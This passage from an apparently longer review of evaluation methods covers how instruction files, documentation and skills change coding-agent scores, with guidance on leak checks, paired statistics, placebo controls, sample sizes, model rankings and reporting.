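| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Agents would be unlikely to write this comment without the instruction, so the file causes nearly all the compliance. For the two Claude models, the effect is large but depends on the wording. The direct instruction worked at least as well as the others for both models, and the conditional one did worse than the direct one in all three combinations where wording made a significant difference. Each style had only one example, so the exact sentence may matter as much as the style. The low scores of the other two models could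 come from the models, the harness or both.

File structure may matter less than wording. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied file size, rule position, the number of files and the presence of a contradictory instruction. According to the summary in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), file structure had no detectable effect on compliance across the study's 1,650 Claude Code sessions.

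Evidence about ordinary conventions is harder to interpret. Voria and colleagues wrote scripts to check 2,053 instructions against the changes agents made in real projects. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Half of the instructions applied to three or fewer changes, which makes extreme results more likely, but the split remained among instructions that applied to at least five.

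These figures don't show how much the files helped, because there was no comparison without them. An agent may use four-space indentation because the file requires it, because the surrounding code uses it, or because most Python code does. The measurement is also rough, since only 71% of the scripts sampled in a manual check tested their instruction correctly. Many important instructions, such as running the linter (a program that looks for style errors and likely bugs), can't be checked from the finished code.

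Sharma's study also does not show how often GPT-5.2 would have followed the rules without the instruction file. With the file alone, 67.0% of changes broke no checked rule. When automatic checks also reported violations to the agent as it worked, the figure rose to 88.3%, and the pass rate rose from 53.0% to 57.3%. This is good evidence for enforcing a rule with a program where possible.

Following the file can also be a problem when the file is wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the actual code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to specific instructions that the repository doesn't already contain, which also leaves less text to go out of date. Under that recommendation,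 the weather project's file would keep the warning about the 25-minute test suite but could drop the description of the folders.

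## Designing the comparison with and without the material

A small gain, such as the 2.4 points that developers' instruction files added on CTXBENCH, may be due to chance. A larger gain can also mislead, because the added text may contain the answers, or any text of the same length might have helped as much. An evaluator can check for both problems but has to plan the extra conditions before the first run.

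### The procedure in eight steps

1. **Fix the purpose.** Write down the claim, the main measure and the smallest gain that would matter. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, put every hypothesis and threshold in a public repository before collecting the data for it. If an evaluator skips this step, the headline result is often the model or group of tasks with the largest gain, with no reason given for the choice.
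2. **Freeze the tasks and tests.** Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, finished all tasks and expected answers before generating any skills. Dong and colleagues record a hash of the inputs and tests with each result, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a file. Without a freeze, the bare pass rate can drift between runs of the same model, and the gain can include repairs to the tasks.
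3. **Write the material without seeing the solutions.** A text fitted to the solutions produces a gain that shrinks on new tasks for the same library.
4. **Search the material for leaked answers.** A typical sign of a leak is a task that goes from almost never solved to almost always solved, with programs that repeat unusual constants from the material.
5. **Run every task under every condition.** Keep the model version, tools and time limit the same, start each run in a fresh workspace, and mix the order of the conditions. Otherwise, the gain may reflect a change in the service or notes left over from an earlier run. Decide beforehand how to score runs that time out, because the choice can change the result.
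6. **Repeat the runs.** Use the same number of repeats for each condition. With single runs, many of the tasks that seem to improve or get worse will switch back when someone runs them again.
7. **Analyse by task.** Average the repeats of each task first, then compare the averages. Treating three repeats as three separate tasks can make the error bars up to 42% too narrow.
8. **Inspect the tasks that changed in either direction.** An average gain can hide tasks that the material made worse, as well as tests that reward a format only the material mentions.

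Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, show how much the fifth step matters. They reanalysed 8,769 public runs of *SkillsBench* and counted timeouts without a score as failures. In the larger of two batches, leaving those runs out would have raised the average score without skills from 26.4% to 31.7% and changed the gain from skills by more than five points on each of 20 tasks. They also point out that prompts in the condition without skills sometimes listed skills anyway. The benchmark's maintainers extracted the prompts from six runs in this condition, and in four of them the OpenHands harness had listed 48 built-in skills of its own.

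### Searching for leaked answers

The check has four parts:

- **Look for copied text.** For each task, search the material for the expected output, distinctive constants, file names and lines of the reference solution. Search again after replacing variable names with placeholders, because a copied call may use different ones.
- **Trace every test to the task statement.** If only the material states something that a test demands, move it to the task statement.
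- **Read the closest matches.** *SkillRevise* (2026) separates reusable guidance from answers, hidden facts about the tests and shortcuts that would solve only one task.
- **Close the other routes to the answer.** Khatri deleted later changes from each project's history and blocked access to GitHub. Dong and colleagues plan to block the publications behind their tasks, log every network request and discard runs that try to reach a blocked source.

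Tracing the tests finds problems that a text search can miss. In the earthquake task from *SkillsBench*, the calculated distance depends on which map projection the program uses. The task statement asks for a projection without saying which, but the skill names one. Zhang and Long ran the official tests on three distances for the same earthquake, and only the 3,878 km from the skill's projection passed. The distance over a spherical Earth, about 3,553 km, failed even though it is the closest of the three to the real distance.

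In a task on protein data, the tests read the stored results of spreadsheet formulas, not the formulas. Zhang and Long prepared two workbooks with the same 143 formulas, but only one contained stored results. That workbook passed all six tests, while the other passed three. A third task, on flood risk, doesn't define what counts as a flood.

These three tasks make up 4% of the combinations of task and model setup in Zhang and Long's data but contribute 17% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. The skills for these tasks also contain useful guidance, so the unstated rules may account for only part of that 17%. But the audit wasn't exhaustive, and other tasks may have the same fault.

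When the check finds a leak, the evaluator should replace the leaked text and rerun the affected tasks. Both the original and the new scores are worth keeping. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the documentation contained the call that the models had to write, and a rerun with different examples showed how they used the rest of the page.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator runs 150 tasks, ten from each of 15 scientific libraries, once with the bare prompt and once with documentation.

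| | Passes with documentation | Fails with documentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with the bare prompt | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| Fails with the bare prompt | 36 | 45 | 81 |
| Total | 96 | 54 | 150 |

The pass rate is 69/150 (46%) without the material and 96/150 (64%) with it, a gain of 18 points. With the material, 36 tasks went from fail to pass and 9 went from pass to fail, which gives the same gain, (36 − 9)/150 = 0.18.

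To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator gives each task a difference of 1 if it passes only with documentation, −1 if it passes only without, and 0 if the result is the same. The average difference is 0.18. The average squared difference is 45/150 = 0.30, because 1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or 0.30 − 0.18² = 0.2676. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured gain and the gain over a very large number of similar tasks, is

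$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2676}{150 - 1}} \approx 0.042$$

or 4.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 18, from about 10 to 26 points.

Someone who had only the two pass rates would have to treat them as results from two unrelated sets of tasks:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54 + 0.64 \times 0.36}{150 - 1}} \approx 0.057$$

The interval would then run from about 7 to 29 points. The paired error is smaller because a task that is easy with one prompt tends to be easy with the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty. An unpaired comparison would require about 270 tasks per prompt to reach the same precision.

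McNemar's test checks whether the changes favour one side more than expected by chance. If documentation made no difference, each of the 45 changed tasks would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 36 to 9 would then occur about once in 15,000 comparisons.

#### Tasks that share a library

The calculation assumes that the 150 tasks are independent, but ten tasks share each library's documentation. If one manual is badly written, all ten may suffer. With groups of equal size m, the standard error grows by a factor of

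$$\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the differences of two tasks from the same library. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is √2.8, or about 1.7. The standard error rises to 7.1 points and the interval widens to about 4 to 32.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for correcting the standard error when tasks fall into groups of unequal size. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error of a model's score. Comparing two prompts on the same tasks removes some of the correlation between tasks from the same library, because the library's general difficulty affects both scores and cancels out. The quality of its manual doesn't cancel out, because only one of the prompts includes the manual. If all the tasks come from one library, no correction can show how much such material would help with another.

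#### Current guidance on error bars

Miller recommends paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two prompts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues go further in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US standards institute. They recommend explicit statistical models, which can separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each task is. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to state which sources of uncertainty their error bars include and how they handled pairing, grouped tasks and repeated runs.

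Many benchmark papers still report scores without formal confidence intervals. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential agent benchmarks that do this, including SWE-bench, and notes that agent runs are often expensive. The calculations take little work. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes errors for grouped tasks and corrects for multiple comparisons. That correction matters because an evaluator who tests four kinds of material on five models makes 20 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one of them would look significant on average even if no material had any effect.

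### Separating knowledge from extra text

A small error bar shows that the augmented prompt helped, but not why. *Cortex* (2026) points out that in a comparison with and without an item, adding text can raise the score whatever the text says, and recommends a placebo as the control. The evaluator in the example could add two conditions. One replaces the documentation with irrelevant text of equal length. The other keeps the documentation but swaps any example that matches the task for an equally long example of a different use.

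| Prompt | Pass rate | Change from the row above | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 46% | – | – |
| Irrelevant text | 48% | 2 points | Any added text |
| Documentation without the task's own example | 58% | 10 points | Usable knowledge |
| Full documentation | 64% | 6 points | An example that matches the task |

The 10 points are the most relevant part for someone who wants to know how much the documentation would help with new tasks. The full 18 points would apply only if the documentation usually contained an example close to what the user needs.

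One assumption behind the split is that the irrelevant text has the same side effects as the documentation. If the irrelevant text also distracts the model and lowers the score by 3 points, while the documentation does not, the true effect of added text is 5 points and that of knowledge is 7. For this reason, Huang treats such text as a control rather than a harmless placebo.

The split also assumes that each part of the material adds the same gain regardless of the order in which the parts are added. In *NovelAPIBench*, usage examples added 66 points to a bare prompt but only 26.5 to one that already contained names and parameters. The 6 points in the table therefore measure what a matching example adds when the rest of the page is present, and the example might add much more by itself. The substitute example must also be as clear and correct as the original, or the 6 points will include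 the difference in quality.

Finally, each part of the gain has its own uncertainty. Suppose 27 tasks changed between the last two rows, with 18 improving and 9 getting worse. The 6-point difference would then have a standard error of 3.4 points and an interval from about −1 to 13. The evaluator could be confident about the total gain but not about the matching example's contribution.

#### What such controls have found

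*Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) used a control of this kind on 1,000 web-development tasks from 50 projects. Yang and Fan matched public skills to suitable projects, giving 117 pairs, and compared the results for each skill with the results for no skill and for an irrelevant skill within 5% of its length. The table shows the changes in pass@2, in points.

| Model | Matching skill instead of none | Irrelevant skill instead of none | Matching skill instead of irrelevant one |
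|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Yang and Fan conclude that the length of the skills distracted Claude and Qwen, while their content misled GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. The evidence for distraction is stronger, because both length effects were statistically significant, whereas the content effects were only slightly above one point and may be noise. Still, the comparison suggests that different models need different remedies. For example, a shorter skill might help Qwen, which did better with relevant content than with irrelevant text.

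Added text can also raise scores. İşcan tested a skill that tells a model to treat its program as a scientific hypothesis and try to refute it. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 34.8% with the bare prompt to 56.7% with the skill. A placebo of the same length, with general programming advice, reached 54.3%, and a version with only the skill's headings reached 56.7%. With only the bare prompt for comparison, a reader would have attributed the 22-point gain to the philosophy of science. The placebo contained sensible advice, though, so it controls for more than length.

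### How many tasks and how many repeats

The number of tasks required depends mainly on the size of the gain and on how many results change between prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ at the usual 5% threshold, with one run per task and prompt, Miller's formula becomes roughly

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{c - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

where c is the share of tasks whose result changes. If 30% change, as in the example, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 230 tasks. If 15% change, it takes about 110. A small pilot can supply an estimate of c.

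Khatri studied the same question by simulating comparisons with known effects. With 17 tasks and three repeats, as in the study's Codex experiment, the simulated comparisons detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. In the simulations, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect required roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

In Khatri's figures for 17 tasks, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, about the same as the chance of detecting a 30-point effect with three repeats. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that adding repeats "barely helps" because most of the variation lies between tasks.

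Miller's formula explains why repeats help and where the benefit ends. If each task has K runs per prompt, the variance of the measured gain is

$$\frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}$$

Here V_tasks measures how much the true gain differs between tasks, and V_runs measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Repeating runs reduces only the contribution of V_runs. In Miller's illustration with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and no number of runs would bring it below about 6.6.

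Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts of the noise across many pairs of models and found that variation between runs is usually the larger. On the 164 HumanEval problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to give a significant result if the evaluator ignores pairing and uses one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared models rather than prompts, but expects even larger reductions in controlled experiments between similar systems.

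For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are at least as useful as repeats, because they reduce both parts of the variance. Repeats are better when tasks take a lot of work to write, which is common in specialised fields. They add little if the model nearly always gives the same result. In Huang's tests, which used the least random setting where possible, all three repeats agreed in 93.4% of cases. Miller advises against choosing that setting just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between tasks.

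### Tasks that the material cannot change

A large benchmark may contain few tasks that can show an effect, because the model always solves some and is far from solving others. İşcan tested whether the skill improved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by at least five points on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The model already solved 95.1% of the problems with the bare prompt, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 4.9 points. İşcan attributes the failure to detect an effect to this ceiling and does not treat it as evidence that the effect is zero.

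Huang's 56 data-science tasks had a similar problem. Without a skill, the models averaged more than 80% on 28 of them and less than 30% on 11. Only 17 were in between, where a skill had the most room to help or harm.

One solution is to select borderline tasks, which the model solves only sometimes, but these differ between agents. Khatri ran 15 tasks on both Claude Code and Codex. The agents' pass rates were strongly correlated (0.75), but six tasks were borderline for only one agent. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded for two tasks from the package manager pdm.

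| Task | Agent | No file | AGENTS.md in the prompt | Notes to look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pdm 3790 | Claude Code | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| pdm 3790 | Codex | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pdm 3769 | Claude Code | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| pdm 3769 | Codex | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A study that tested only Claude Code could find an effect only on the first task, while one that tested only Codex could find it only on the second. Khatri suggests this may explain why studies of instruction files disagree. This difference between the agents could explain conflicting pass rates, but not the faster runs that Lulla and colleagues reported.

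Evaluators need to screen tasks separately for each agent, using a measure of effort that is comparable across agents. Khatri first measured effort by the number of turns in a session. Codex always reports one turn, so the screen wrongly discarded eight demanding tasks until Khatri counted tool calls instead.

Screening can also create a false gain. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task whichever prompt it gets. It will fail three screening runs in a row 34% of the time. If the evaluator keeps only tasks the model failed in all three runs, and uses those runs as the baseline, the pass rate will appear to rise from 0% to 30% in the next runs, which include the material. The baseline has to come from runs made after the tasks are selected.

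Even with fresh runs, the gain on borderline tasks alone is usually larger than the gain on the original mix of tasks, as with the selected tasks in *SkillsBench*.

### When the difference is not significant

If a difference is not statistically significant, chance could explain it, but the material may still have an effect. To show that the effect is negligible, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before the runs, the evaluator chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the effect is above the lower limit and below the upper one. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

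Showing that documentation has little or no effect usually takes more tasks than detecting a gain. If documentation had no effect on average but 30% of the results still changed from one run to the next, you would need about 1,000 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is less than five percentage points in either direction.

Khatri applied a stricter version, with a 95% interval, to the null results for instruction files. The differences between conditions were bounded below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. Khatri calls these bounds descriptive because the study was too small to firmly claim equivalence. They are surprisingly tight for an experiment that would often miss a 30-point effect, probably because most tasks always passed or always failed, so their differences were zero, which narrowed the interval.

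Khatri looked at four tasks that Codex solved only sometimes, where an effect could have appeared. Codex passed 58% of the runs on these tasks without a context file and 42% with AGENTS.md. Khatri takes this as evidence that the null result holds on such tasks, but the difference is two runs out of twelve.

The same issue limits what Huang's larger study can show. The models solved 68.3% of the tasks with no skill, 67.5% with a generated skill and 66.9% with an irrelevant skill about setting up office supplies. The interval for the generated skill's effect runs from −3.8 to +2.0 points, which falls within a five-point margin. But on the 17 tasks in the middle range, where a skill had the most room to change the result, the interval runs from −11.1 to +5.2 points, so the study can't rule out a substantial loss or a gain of about five points on those tasks.

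Huang also acknowledges that the study had no positive control, a condition that ought to raise the score. In a documentation test, the positive control could be the exact pages needed for each task, chosen by someone who has seen the solution. If even those pages do not help, the tasks may be unsuitable for detecting a gain from any documentation.

### Reading the tasks that changed

The last step in the example is to read the 36 tasks that passed only with documentation and the 9 that passed only without it. Some of these differences will be due to chance. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a task with either prompt, the two results will differ half the time. If the benchmark included 36 tasks like this, about 18 would have different results, nine in each direction, so all 9 tasks that passed only without documentation could be noise. The evaluator should run the 45 tasks several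 more times before trying to explain the differences.

To measure how much such losses shrink, Zhang and Long selected combinations of task and model setup in which skills appeared to lower the score, then measured the loss again in runs they had set aside. The average loss fell from 55.6 points to 6.9. The remaining loss was statistically significant, so skills probably do some harm in some cases, but far less than the original figures suggested. In a separate test of each of the 83 tasks, 30 had significant gains and none had a significant loss.

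Changes that persist are worth reading because they can show how the material does harm. In one of Huang's data-cleaning tasks, the instructions were to fill in missing ages with the median, but the skill's general notes recommended copying the previous value in the column. The model followed the notes. An evaluator could correct this by deleting the notes or limiting when they apply.

Keeping the material only for tasks that seemed to need it can produce an apparent gain even when the material has no effect, if the same runs are used to choose the tasks and to score the result. Zhang and Long tested rules of this kind, such as loading a skill only if the score without it was below 80%. Three of the rules appeared to add 1.7 to 2.8 points when scored on the runs used to make the decisions. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels "with" and "without", which removes any real effect,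 the same rules appeared to add 3.5 to 6.1 points.

Zhang and Long explain the effect with a task that has a 70% chance of success with or without the skill. In 34% of cases, all three runs without the skill succeed, so the rule drops the skill and records 100% instead of 70%. This adds about 10 points on average by chance alone. On held-out runs, none of the rules produced a significant gain.

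## Comparing models and reporting the score

The gain from adding domain material to the prompt differs between models, so the model that does best with a bare prompt may not do best with documentation or skills.

### How skills change the order of models

*SkillsBench* ran 15 models in the same harness, OpenHands, with and without skills. The table shows the six models whose rank changed by at least four places between the two conditions.

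| Model | Bare | Rank | With skills | Rank | Runs that used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 8 | 58.4% | 2 | 76.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 10 | 53.0% | 6 | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 12 | 50.1% | 8 | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 4 | 48.2% | 9 | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 6 | 47.2% | 10 | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% | 9 | 41.4% | 13 | 62.5% |

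Each of these pass rates has a margin of error of about six points, calculated by the method Li and colleagues use for their error bars. Many models are closer together than that. The models ranked fifth to eighth without skills are within 1.1 points of one another, and those ranked third to seventh with skills are within 1.3. On the same assumptions, two models have to differ by about eight points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

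Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 21 change order when the agents have skills. Only one of these pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM 5.1, has a gap larger than the margin of error both with and without skills. Gemini 3.5 Flash leads by 8.4 points without skills and trails by 10.2 points with them. In each of the other 20 pairs, at least one of the two gaps could easily be noise. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is well behind GLM 5.1 with skills, but the two are level without them.

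Even the one clear reversal is uncertain, because the error bars treat the three runs of each task as independent. GLM 5.1 gained 18.6 points more than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 95% interval for that difference is about 7 to 30 points if all runs are independent, but −2 to 39 if repeats of a task always give the same result. The correct interval is somewhere between these two, and comparing the models task by task would probably narrow it. This pair is also the most striking of 105, so a repeat of the experiment would probably show a smaller reversal.

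Gemini 3.5 Flash opened skills less often than most models, but that does not fully explain its small gain. Kimi K2.6 opened them about as rarely, in 57.9% of runs, but gained 20.6 points. When Gemini 3.5 Flash did open a skill, it solved the task in 51.0% of runs, compared with 61.7% for GLM 5.1.

*SkillsBench* therefore gives good reason to expect gains to differ between models, but weak evidence for most of the new ranks. GPT-5.5 ranks first and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite last in both conditions.

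### Four robot agents with the same skills

*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) found a more extreme change, though in robotics. Four agents controlled a simulated robot on 100 tasks, using basic controls in one condition and only packaged skills in the other. Some of these skills call separately trained models that turn camera images and instructions into movements.

With skills, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 11% to 63%, and Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 each gained about 20 points. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 92% to 61%. All four agents finished between 61% and 64%, and 100 tasks are too few to distinguish scores that close.

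The final scores depended so heavily on the skills that they are a poor measure of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate ranged from 36% to 77% across five sets of skills, far more than the difference between the agents. A software skill that contains most of the required program, like the one for the flood task in *SkillsBench*, could likewise even out coding agents' scores.

GPT-6 Astra's score fell because the skills replaced controls that it already used well, so the fall reflects a restriction rather than added knowledge. When it could choose between the skills and those controls, it reached 85% and used 14% fewer tokens than with the controls alone.

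### How much wording changes by itself

Scores also vary when the prompt contains no specialised knowledge. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, tested five additions to a prompt: the function's signature, two examples of inputs and outputs, a list of available packages, an instruction to think step by step, and a persona ("a software developer who follows best coding practices"). They tried all 32 combinations on 221 Python functions from real projects, with three runs per prompt.

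GPT-4o's pass@1 was lowest (47.1%) when the prompt added only the instruction to think step by step, and highest (57.5%) when it added the signature and examples. Only the signature and the examples had a statistically significant effect on correctness, and the examples did not significantly help the Mistral model. Using all five additions did worse than using only the signature and examples.

Averaged over all the prompts, GPT-4o solved 52.2% of the tasks, Llama 3 70B solved 50.5% and Mistral 22B solved 46.9%. Changing the prompt moved GPT-4o's score about twice as much as changing the model moved the average score. If two developers each test with their own prompt, a five-point gap between their models' scores may come entirely from the prompts.

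In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) ranked six models on seven benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and medicine. They tested the models with the standard prompt from HELM, an established testing framework, and with four alternatives. When each model used its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows three of the changes.

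| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench, calculations from patient notes | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% / 21.0% | 34.7% / 35.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, difficult general questions | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1% / 76.3% | 78.4% / 80.6% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0% / 81.1% | 84.2% / 90.7% |

The scores have margins of error of two to three points, so the swap on MMLU-Pro may be chance. On MedCalc-Bench, a 13-point lead disappeared, which is much too large a change to be chance. This happened because o3 Mini always reasons before answering, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without its reasoning mode, did so only when the prompt told it to. HELM's prompt did not include that instruction.

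That one instruction accounts for most of the improvement in the study. It raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and programs that searched for better prompts reached 66.3%. Aali and colleagues picked each model's best prompt using the final test scores, which slightly inflates the results because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

Even trivial changes can affect a ranking. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, blank lines, quotation marks and rewordings that kept the meaning. A single kind of edit changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases.

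Many of these changes in order were small, since even a swap between two neighbours counts. Adding spaces around punctuation left the rankings nearly intact, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. Adding blank lines before and after the question lowered the correlation more, to 0.63. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so they cannot separate the effect of the wording from variation between runs.

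### Whether rigid scoring exaggerates the effect

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. On the science quiz ARC-Challenge, for example, changing the answer labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models. The usual scoring method for such quizzes compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, so a model can lose points for expressing the right answer in another form.

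Researchers wrote 12 versions of each prompt and scored the answers twice, once with the usual rigid method and once with a language model that judged whether the meaning was right. The table shows how well the models' rankings agreed across the 12 versions.

| Benchmark | Models | Rigid scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
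| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The results support the argument more strongly on some benchmarks than on others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rankings still agreed only moderately after the scoring changed. On MATH, the rankings were stable with both scoring methods because the ordinary scoring program already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions.

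Individual answers can also change with the prompt even when the ranking of models stays the same. Human annotators checked GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under all 12 prompts. The model got 16 of the 50 questions right with some prompts and wrong with others.

This objection also applies to *Brittlebench*. On its multiple-choice questions, a model had to put the letter of its answer inside a particular tag, and a script read only the text in that tag. A correct answer without the tag would score zero.

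Hua and colleagues did not test any programming benchmarks. Code scored by running tests is most like MATH, since a program can pass however its author names the variables or arranges the steps. The scoring is still rigid in some places, because a script has to find the program in the model's reply and the function has to take its arguments in the order the tests use.

The study by Khojah and colleagues shows how much the second of these can matter. Their tests corrected the function's name automatically but not its arguments. Without the signature in the prompt, programs crashed more often because the model had guessed the wrong number or order of arguments, which the task statement did not specify. With the signature included, adding both the examples and the instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score by only 0.1 points. Part of the ten-point range therefore comes from underspecified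 tasks rather than sensitivity to style.

Some failures on code are real, however. When Romanou and colleagues garbled words in HumanEval prompts, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3 32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models had copied broken words such as `numbe r` into their programs, which then could not run. But a split variable name is a different problem from a typo in a sentence, and the researchers checked only the multiple-choice benchmarks to see whether their changes preserved meaning.

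Llama scored higher than Qwen on HumanEval under every group of changes for which the paper reports scores. When the task statement is complete and the tests are sound, wording probably affects the ranking of code models less than the multiple-choice results suggest. The gains from domain material are less likely to be an artifact of scoring, unless the material also supplies a format that the tests require.

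### Choosing prompts for a fair comparison

The method of comparison can change which model ranks higher, as the following invented example shows. Two models attempt the same tasks with three versions of a manual page.

| Version of the page | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 61% | 66% |
| Average | 60.3% | 58.7% |

An evaluator who uses only version 1 will report that A leads by 8 points. If each model gets its best version, B leads by 5. On average, A leads by less than 2.

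#### One prompt for every model

Using a single prompt takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. HELM's developers also wanted their simple, generic prompts to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations", as quoted by Aali and colleagues. Such models benefit users who write ordinary requests.

The same prompt can favour some models over others. Li and colleagues point out that Anthropic trained the Claude models with awareness of the skill format, which may help those models in *SkillsBench*. How an evaluator prepares the material can also favour one model. Zi and colleagues revised their detailed prompts until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could pass with them. In *Embodied Skill Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the skills that the other agents received.

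#### The best prompt for each model

Searching for each model's best prompt prevents a model from ranking below another only because the prompt didn't include an instruction to reason, as happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MedCalc-Bench. In the study by Aali and colleagues, even the most expensive automatic search cost less than $10.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as equal effort. Two models can each get 15 attempts at a better prompt, but if the person writing the prompts has worked with one model for a year, the comparison still favours that model. As with any tuning, the evaluator also has to choose the prompts using practice tasks that are separate from the scored ones.

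#### A range of prompts

Reporting results for several prompts shows whether the ranking of the models depends on the prompt. Aali and colleagues recommend this for public leaderboards. It also shows how consistent each model is, which a pass rate does not. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote HumanEval problems in the style of developers in various moods, such as frustrated, tired or excited. They conclude that a model's pass rate and its stability are largely unrelated. With a measured correlation of −0.43, 14 models are too few to establish this, but the more accurate models were not clearly more stable.

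One objection to reporting a range of scores is that it takes many more runs. *SkillsBench* needed 4,698 runs with one version of each skill, and five versions would take 23,490. The range also depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. Adding prompts can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but never narrow it, and a few prompts full of stray quotation marks can make a model look unreliable to people who would never write that way.

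For most comparisons with domain material, a reasonable compromise is to run every model with the bare prompt and with one shared version of the material. The evaluator can then repeat the closest comparisons with two or three versions written by different people. If the models' ranking changes between versions, the report should call them tied for that use. Searching fully for each model's best prompt is worth the effort mainly for claims about the highest performance the models can reach.

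### A reporting checklist

Whichever method an evaluator chooses, readers need enough detail to judge what the score means. The table lists what to report and applies the list to *SkillsBench*, whose leaderboard ranks models by their scores with skills.

| What to report | What *SkillsBench* discloses |
|---|---|
| Pass rates with and without the material, on the same tasks | Both, for all 18 combinations of model and harness |
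| The full material and its version | The skills are public, but the results combine submissions labelled v0.1 and v1.1 |
| Who wrote the material, and whether they had seen the tasks, solutions or tests | A general statement, which an outside review disputes |
| How the material reached the model, and how often the model used it | Both, with a count for every combination |
| The harness, its version and its settings | The names and main settings, but not the versions |
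| Intervals for both pass rates and for the gain | Intervals for the pass rates only |
| Tasks that got worse | Nine of the 13 by name, and a chart of every task and model |
| Runs that the evaluator left out or replaced | The rule for choosing runs |

The disclosure is good overall, and it has already proved useful. Because the runs are public, Zhang and Long could reanalyse them.

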